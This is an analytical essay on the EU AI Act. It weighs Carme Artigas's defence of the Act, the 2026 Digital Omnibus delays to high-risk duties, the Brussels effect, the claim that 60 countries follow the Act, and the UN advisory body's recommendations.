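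Having one law for the whole EU also helps small companies, because a start-up that had to follow a different AI law in each of 27 countries would be worse off than it is under the Act. In Axios' *Inside Europe's AI playbook* (2026), Magnus Brunner, the commissioner for internal affairs, rejects the charge that European rules stifle innovation and contrasts the Act with the fragmented, state-by-state approach of the United States. But companies only benefit from a single law if national supervisors interpret it in the same way, and Raposo thinks it is still unclear how the national authorities and the AI Office will work together.

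### The comparison with energy companies

In October 2026 Artigas also argued that Europe can set its own rules for the big technology companies even though it relies on their models and infrastructure. "We depend on the energy companies and we also regulate them," she told Esteban García. She wants the EU to decide which parts of the AI value chain it should control, with particular attention to energy and industrial data.

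Artigas's comparison with energy is a good answer to anyone who thinks a region must build a technology before it may regulate it, since no such rule holds for energy. Macron's remark about regulating things that Europe no longer produces can sound like that view. But he mainly feared that strict rules would be one reason Europe stopped producing them, and the comparison does not address that.

It also works less well for AI than for electricity. A power company can't move its plants and cables out of a country when it dislikes a rule, but a software company can keep a product out of Europe. Apple, for example, has not released its new AI version of the Siri assistant in the EU. Virkkunen told Axios in June 2026 that this was Apple's decision and that nothing in the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large platforms, prevented a release. Even if she is right, European customers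 went without the product. European companies that build on American models would have more to lose from such a decision than Apple's customers do.

Her call for control over parts of the value chain addresses this weakness better than the comparison does. Europe would have something to bargain with if it had its own energy supply and industrial data for AI. But that would take investment, which Parsons and Vestager also asked for.

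### The Digital Omnibus on AI

The companies that wanted to stop the clock got part of their wish. On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, and the Council gave its final approval on 29 June 2026, as Aquí Europa's *La UE aprueba definitivamente el paquete de simplificación de la normativa* (2026) reported. It entered into force on 27 July, six days before the first high-risk duties were due to start. It moved these dates:

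| | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for high-risk systems in the listed uses, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as lifts | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Deadline for each member state to have a sandbox running | August 2026 | August 2027 |

It also postponed some transparency duties for systems already on the market. The companies had wanted to delay the duties for general-purpose models as well, but those had begun in August 2025 and stayed in place.

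The amendment simplifies some obligations for smaller organisations, according to ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*. It also creates an EU-level sandbox, run by the AI Office, that gives priority to small firms, start-ups and "small mid-caps", companies that have just outgrown the EU's definition of a small or medium-sized business. Makers of regulated products can have one body check their products under the AI Act and the existing product rules at the same time. Raposo doubts how much this will help, because few bodies are qualified to do both.

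The amendment also added a ninth ban, which covers sexual images made without consent and AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. Raposo, who dislikes most of the amendment, calls this ban "a good rule" that closes a real gap.

The European Parliament's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing by its research service, gives two kinds of reason for the delay. One is hold-ups in naming national authorities and in publishing harmonised standards, which are technical specifications that a company can follow to show that it complies, without having to prove separately that it meets each requirement. If the duties had started on time, the start-up with the CV tool would have had to meet them without this help. The briefing also gives reducing the regulatory burden as an aim. The law firm Garrigues places the proposal among twelve packages of amendments that followed Draghi's recommendations, and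 Axios reported that the delay came after industry complained that the Act could impede innovation.

The Omnibus fixes a practical problem, but it is also a partial concession to the critics. Late standards justify a postponement. They do not explain why the EU also simplified obligations for smaller organisations, which makes sense only if legislators thought the original ones were too heavy for them. But legislators did not accept the larger charge that the Act handicaps European firms. They kept the grading by risk, the rules for models and most of the high-risk requirements, and they added to the list of bans.

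Critics of the Act's burden wanted bigger changes. Raposo calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". She points out that the European standards bodies are still working on the standards and want them to serve fields as different as healthcare and policing, so companies may still be waiting for usable ones when the new date arrives. She says the Omnibus "gives everyone more time to remain uncertain". *The European Union needs more than the digital omnibus* (2025), from the Brussels think tank Bruegel, similarly judged that the Commission's plans for AI and other digital rules introduced new inconsistencies and fell "far short of transformative reform".

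Defenders of the Act saw the delay as a retreat. Before the Commission made its proposal, the civil liberties group Liberties asked it, in *Digital Omnibus Simplification Must Not Be Tool for Deregulation* (2025), to reject "out of hand" calls to pause the Act's timetable. When the new timetable took effect, de la Serna's *El reglamento europeo de IA llega a su aplicación general* (2026) reported that the EU had postponed the law's main safeguards, including protection against tools used in employment and migration. Whatever the reason for the delay, it will harm job applicants whom biased programs reject in 2027.

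Postponement does little to remedy the handicap, because American companies that sell high-risk systems in Europe get the same extra time as European ones. It may help small European companies somewhat more, since the Act's duties burden them more. But a start-up that had prepared for August 2026 had already spent money that a slower rival could keep, and companies that have seen one postponement may now wait for another. Postponement therefore weakens the certainty that Artigas and Vestager both presented as the law's benefit to business.

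Seven weeks after the Omnibus entered into force, Artigas (2026) returned to the industry's motives in *La IA se ha caído de un guindo*, an opinion piece whose title uses a Spanish idiom for naivety. She wrote that the AI industry had known about its own risks for years and had spent those years avoiding oversight. Someone who believes this is unlikely to have much sympathy for companies that ask for more time. But it does not address the problem facing the start-up in Valencia, which may be willing to comply and still has no finished standard to follow.

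## Her claim that the Act sets a standard for the world

Artigas also defends the Act as a model for other countries. This matters to the dispute about European firms because a start-up in Valencia would be at less of a disadvantage if its foreign rivals had to meet similar rules at home.

In her 2024 essay, Artigas wrote that Europeans disliked two ways of developing technology. In one, a handful of large companies hold the data, and in the other, governments hold it and can use AI for surveillance and social control. She named no countries, but the descriptions fit the United States and China. She said Europe offered a "third way" that combined technological development with protecting fundamental rights. When the Commission proposed the Act in 2021, she wrote, "nobody followed us", but the third way became "the only way" after ChatGPT made everyone worry about AI.

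That last step does not follow, because governments can share a worry and disagree about the remedy, and by her own account they did. She wrote that the prospect of the EU imposing its model pushed other countries towards voluntary codes and self-regulation. Her examples, all from the autumn of 2023, are the G7's Hiroshima code of conduct for AI developers, President Biden's executive order on AI, and the Bletchley Declaration from a summit in Britain. She called them great initiatives but "insufficient", and complained that they concentrated on distant existential risks and left out present ones such as discrimination, disinformation and surveillance.

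She has a good case against relying on voluntary commitments. In an interview with the technology site Dataconomy, she said that companies' ethical codes are usually voluntary and unenforceable, and that real governance needs ways to hold companies to account. Biden's successor revoked his order in January 2025, which supports her on a related point, since a president cannot repeal a law that way. But her complaint about present risks is unfair to the order. Crum (2025) points out in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* that the order dealt with the effects of AI on workers and jobs, which the Act does not.

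### Four meanings of "standard"

People who call the Act a global standard may mean any of these things:

- Foreign companies must obey it when they sell in the EU.
- Companies choose to apply it everywhere, because one set of rules is simpler than several. This is the de facto Brussels effect.
- Other states copy it into their own laws, which is the de jure Brussels effect.
- People around the world come to accept its limits on what AI may do.

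Greenleaf makes a similar division in *EU AI Act*, but one part is the adoption of EU rules in international agreements and technical standards, rather than shared moral limits.

Artigas mainly asserts the last two. She wrote in the essay that the Act is "a moral standard" as well as a legal and technical one, because it shows the world what Europeans do not accept from AI. In September 2024 she told the industry meeting in Santander that the EU had set the path "that more than 60 countries have already followed", including China and the United States, Newsbook reported.

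The duty on foreign companies is the easiest to establish, because it is in the law. Article 2 covers sales by foreign companies such as the Texan start-up, and also systems that run outside the EU if someone uses their output inside it. If the start-up ranks CVs on its own computers in Texas and sends the list to an employer in Madrid, it has to comply. But this is a condition for doing business in Europe, like those every large market sets, and it doesn't protect a job applicant in Dallas.

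### Do companies apply the rules everywhere?

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" to explain why companies often follow EU rules in countries that do not require them to. She gives five conditions. Almada and Radu (2024), in *The Brussels Side-Effect*, applied them to the Act, with roughly these results:

| Condition | Does AI meet it? |
|---|---|
| The EU market is too large to give up | Yes, for most global providers |
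| The EU is able to write and enforce the rules | Largely, thanks to its AI experts and its experience with product safety |
| The rules are stricter than those elsewhere | For the bans, the most capable models and some aspects of high-risk systems, but not for most other AI |
| Providers cannot escape by moving abroad | Yes, although some can declare that their system is not high-risk |
| A separate version for the EU would cost too much | It depends on the product |

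Most of the disagreement is about the last condition. Alex Engler examined it product by product in Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact*, written while the Act was still a draft. He expected a strong effect on AI in regulated goods such as medical devices and lifts, because factories save money by making one version. Even there, the EU can insist on rules but does not write them alone, because foreign manufacturers and governments take part in the international bodies that influence the technical standards.

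Engler considered hiring software very similar to the CV tool, whose developer builds separate models for different jobs and regions anyway, if only because the languages differ. He thought such a developer would follow the Act in Europe and choose what to keep elsewhere. It might log the system's activity everywhere, since that costs little once the feature exists, but human oversight and careful data checks cost money for every system. LinkedIn's tools for finding candidates, by contrast, draw on one worldwide network of users, so a change made for Europe would probably reach everyone. LinkedIn's owner, Microsoft, would then have a reason to lobby against conflicting laws in other countries, which can turn company practice into legislation.

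He also expected most websites to tell all visitors when they are talking to a chatbot, because adding a notice is easy. That would be a true Brussels effect, though a minor one.

Engler's analysis did not cover the later chapter on general-purpose models. Almada and Radu think such models strengthen the effect, because few companies can afford to train them and a special European version may cost too much. Crum is more sceptical that the effect applies to AI as a whole. Customers can replace one model with another fairly easily, but they find it hard to leave a social network that all their contacts use. He therefore expects a more fragmented market, in which providers adapt their products to each country.

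These views are more compatible than they seem, because they concern different stages of production. A developer that makes its model safer to satisfy the AI Office will probably sell the safer model everywhere, but companies that build products on the model can still vary those products by country. Some of the developer's duties, such as giving documents to European authorities, do little for people elsewhere.

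Some evidence suggests that companies outside Europe are paying attention to the Act. *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, a 2026 opinion article in The Brussels Times, cites a Thomson Reuters Foundation analysis of almost 3,000 companies. Nearly half of those that mention the Act in their disclosures have their headquarters outside the EU, and American companies are the largest group among them. But a company may mention the Act only because it sells in Europe, so the figure doesn't measure how many apply it at home. The article also notes that some American firms responded to earlier EU laws by redesigning only their European services.

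### The 60 countries

Artigas's claim about 60 countries would be the best evidence that states are copying the Act if she had named them. Newsbook's report doesn't list them, and the figure doesn't appear in AMETIC's *Carme Artigas, copresidenta del Órgano Consultivo de Alto Nivel sobre IA* (2024), the organiser's press release on the speech. She may have been counting every country with any AI policy or strategy, which would make the number plausible. But a strategy is not a risk-based law, and many of these strategies were not influenced by the Act. Canada and China published theirs in 2017, four years before the Commission proposed the Act.

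The two countries she did name are poor examples. Almada (2025) writes in *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation?* that China "has largely followed its own regulatory path". China's rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023, while Artigas was still negotiating the Act. Chinese officials therefore had no European law to follow, though they could have read the EU's drafts.

The United States had no federal law like the Act when she spoke, and Almada reports that President Trump has since signalled his opposition to EU rules that he considers unfair. Science|Business reported that Artigas herself, less than three months after speaking in Santander, accused the United States of promoting the story that the Act kills innovation. If the United States is campaigning against Europe's path, it is hard to see how it could also be following it.

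Laws in individual American states support her claim better. Lawyers describe Colorado's AI Act as influenced by the EU's approach. California, New York and Illinois have also passed laws, but these deal with the developers of the most capable models. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, will make large developers publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. These duties resemble the EU's for models with systemic risk. But some details suggest a separate origin. California's law covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold in the Biden order, rather than the EU's 10^25. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, the law firm Morrison Foerster reported in July 2026. The EU Act has no such requirement. The state legislators may have borrowed ideas from Brussels,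 but they were also dealing with the same companies and risks, which is enough to explain much of the similarity.

Elsewhere, the clearest cases of influence are in Latin America. Almada writes that the bill before Brazil's legislators in early 2025 took its framework from the Act and tried to strengthen the protection of fundamental rights. Greenleaf cites Chile as another country emulating the Act. South Korea and Japan have passed laws that put more weight on promoting innovation and avoid some of the Act's stricter requirements. However, South Korea's law, in force since January 2026, has a category of "high-impact" AI much like the EU's high-risk one.

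Musthafa and Arundhati (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Governance Beyond Borders*, see more influence than Almada does. They argue that some countries have adopted provisions of the Act, and that ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states, has included elements of it in its policy documents. Such documents express a shared political commitment but fall short of the binding rules that Artigas thinks necessary. The record as a whole shows that the Act has influenced several legislatures, but it does not show anything close to 60 countries following it.

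### One experiment among several

Crum thinks the idea of a world standard misdescribes what is happening. He prefers a theory called experimentalist governance, in which governments facing the same problem do not know which rules will work, so they try different ones and copy what succeeds. On this view, the EU offers other governments an example and also learns from them.

Part of Crum's evidence is the text of the Act. He thinks other countries may well copy the outright bans, which are specific. Most of the rest sets out procedures under which companies assess their own systems and standards bodies fill in the details later, so a foreign legislature that copied the law would be copying something unfinished. The Act also regulates high-risk systems mainly through national authorities and general-purpose models through the AI Office, and Crum suggests that one of these approaches may eventually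 dominate.

This describes the record better than Artigas's "only way" does. It also fits her interest in sandboxes, where regulators find out what works. But the Digital Omnibus has delayed the experiment's main results, so no country can see how the duties on hiring or credit-scoring systems work in practice until December 2027. Other governments can learn sooner from the rules on general-purpose models, which already apply.

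The postponement may also damage the EU's credibility. Funcas' *Dependencia europea de la tecnología estadounidense* (2026), a Spanish think tank's analysis of the proposed delay, called it understandable but warned that announcing strict rules and then delaying them could weaken the Brussels effect and leave room for other countries to develop alternatives. A government that had copied the original timetable would now be imposing duties on its companies more than a year before the EU did, and ministers elsewhere will probably consider that before adopting another European model.

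It also weakens an economic argument for going first. Some European policymakers hoped that EU companies would adapt to the rules early and then have an advantage when the rest of the world adopted them. As Engler noted, this works only if the rest of the world does adopt them. It also requires EU companies to adapt early, and many will now wait.

### The moral standard

Almada and Radu argue that if many more countries copied the Act, this could undermine the values that the EU wants to spread. The EU can make laws only where its member states have given it the power, and it has no general power to legislate on fundamental rights. It therefore based the Act on its power over the single market and adapted the method it uses for product safety.

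That method treats risk as the probability of an accident multiplied by the severity of the harm. It suits a lift that may fall much better than it suits some violations of rights, such as harms that can't be quantified or practices that do little damage each time but a lot in total. If a hundred employers use the same slightly biased CV tool, an applicant's chances may be slightly lower at every one of them. Private standards bodies also do much of the work of turning legal requirements into technical ones, and Almada and Radu doubt that such bodies have the legitimacy to settle questions about rights.

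Brazil or Chile could legislate on rights directly, since they do not share the EU's limitations. A country that copied the Act, perhaps because it had few experts of its own, would import those limitations unnecessarily. This warning is serious, but it matters most where the copy replaces something better. In a country with no rules, an imperfect law like this would probably still protect people more than none.

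Their argument also makes it harder to call the Act a moral standard. The bans come closest to one, since they rest on a judgement that some uses are wrong whatever their benefits. But they apply only within the EU's reach, and Almada and Radu point out that providers can still sell the banned systems in countries that allow them. The exceptions for police and the exclusion of military systems, which Artigas negotiated or accepted, make the limits less absolute even within the EU.

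Her moral concerns also go further than the Act. She told Esteban García in October 2026 that the great right under threat from AI is the freedom to form one's own opinion. The Act's ban on manipulative techniques and its labelling rules for deepfakes partly protect that freedom. But the Act does not regulate most recommendation systems, which influence what people read. Some other jurisdictions have proposed stricter rules for them.

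Governments agree on some of the underlying concerns. Crum mentions the statement on inclusive and sustainable AI from the Paris summit of February 2025, which shares many of the Act's aims but doesn't refer to it as a major source. All the EU's member states supported the statement, and so did China, whose model of technology Artigas seems to have had in mind when she described what Europe rejected. The United States and Britain refused to sign. Governments can evidently use the same language about safety and inclusion without agreeing on what governments or companies may do with AI.

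### From Brussels to the United Nations

In the essay, Artigas presented the Act as a model that "paves the way" to global governance, on which she was working at the UN. The advisory body she co-chaired published its final report, the UN's *Governing AI for Humanity*, in September 2024. It made seven recommendations:

- an international scientific panel on AI;
- a policy dialogue on how to govern it;
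- an exchange for AI standards;
- a network to develop countries' skills and capacity;
- a global fund;
- a global framework for AI data;
- an AI office within the UN secretariat.

None of these would ban anything or put duties on companies. According to GZERO Media's *The UN unveils plan for AI*, the panel's volunteer experts would report every year on risks and opportunities, and the dialogue would bring governments and others together twice a year.

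Artigas also opposed a new international agency for AI. She said in New York in November 2024 that the UN already had treaties and bodies that dealt with many of the issues (Burleigh, 2024, *This United Nations AI official explains why she doesn’t want an international agency*). She cited the Geneva Conventions on defence and the World Intellectual Property Organization on intellectual property. She told Dataconomy that the existing agencies needed better coordination. Relying on them is a reasonable way to avoid duplication, but the Geneva Conventions predate modern AI by decades, and neither example covers a program that ranks job applicants.

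Her other concern at the UN was exclusion. *Unlocking AI's potential for all*, an article she wrote with her co-chair James Manyika, a senior Google executive, reported that only seven countries had taken part in every one of a sample of major AI governance efforts outside the UN, while 118, mostly in the Global South, had taken part in none. She cited these figures in the same speech as her claim about 60 followers, but the two are in tension. If 118 countries have had no say in the main efforts to govern AI, a law that Europeans wrote for themselves is a doubtful candidate for a world standard, however good it is. The UN can at least include those countries in its discussions.

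She warned in Santander that there would be no global governance unless the body's proposals were approved. Governments have since put at least two of them into practice, a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel, made up of 40 experts from every region, produced a preliminary report for the first dialogue, which the UN scheduled for 6 and 7 July 2026 in Geneva. In its statement to the dialogue, published in EEAS's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, the EU highlighted its investments in supercomputers and data centres, so even there it did not present itself only as a regulator.

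The essay lists "interoperable" technical and legislative standards among the things the world still needs. Interoperable rules differ, but they are compatible enough that a company can use the same tests and documents in several countries. That would help the start-up in Valencia if it wanted to sell its CV tool in Brazil and South Korea. Almada thinks this is realistic because regulators already share concepts. For instance, the Act's definition of an AI system comes from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. He also sees a danger in going much further, since laws based on the same ideas could all fail when the technology changes.

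But interoperability is a much weaker aim than a single standard, and it leaves out the Act's bans, the part Artigas values most. Two countries can recognise each other's safety tests while one bans social scoring and the other practises it. A worldwide ban would need the consent of governments that want to use such systems, and she acknowledged in the essay that the UN has only as much authority as its member states allow.
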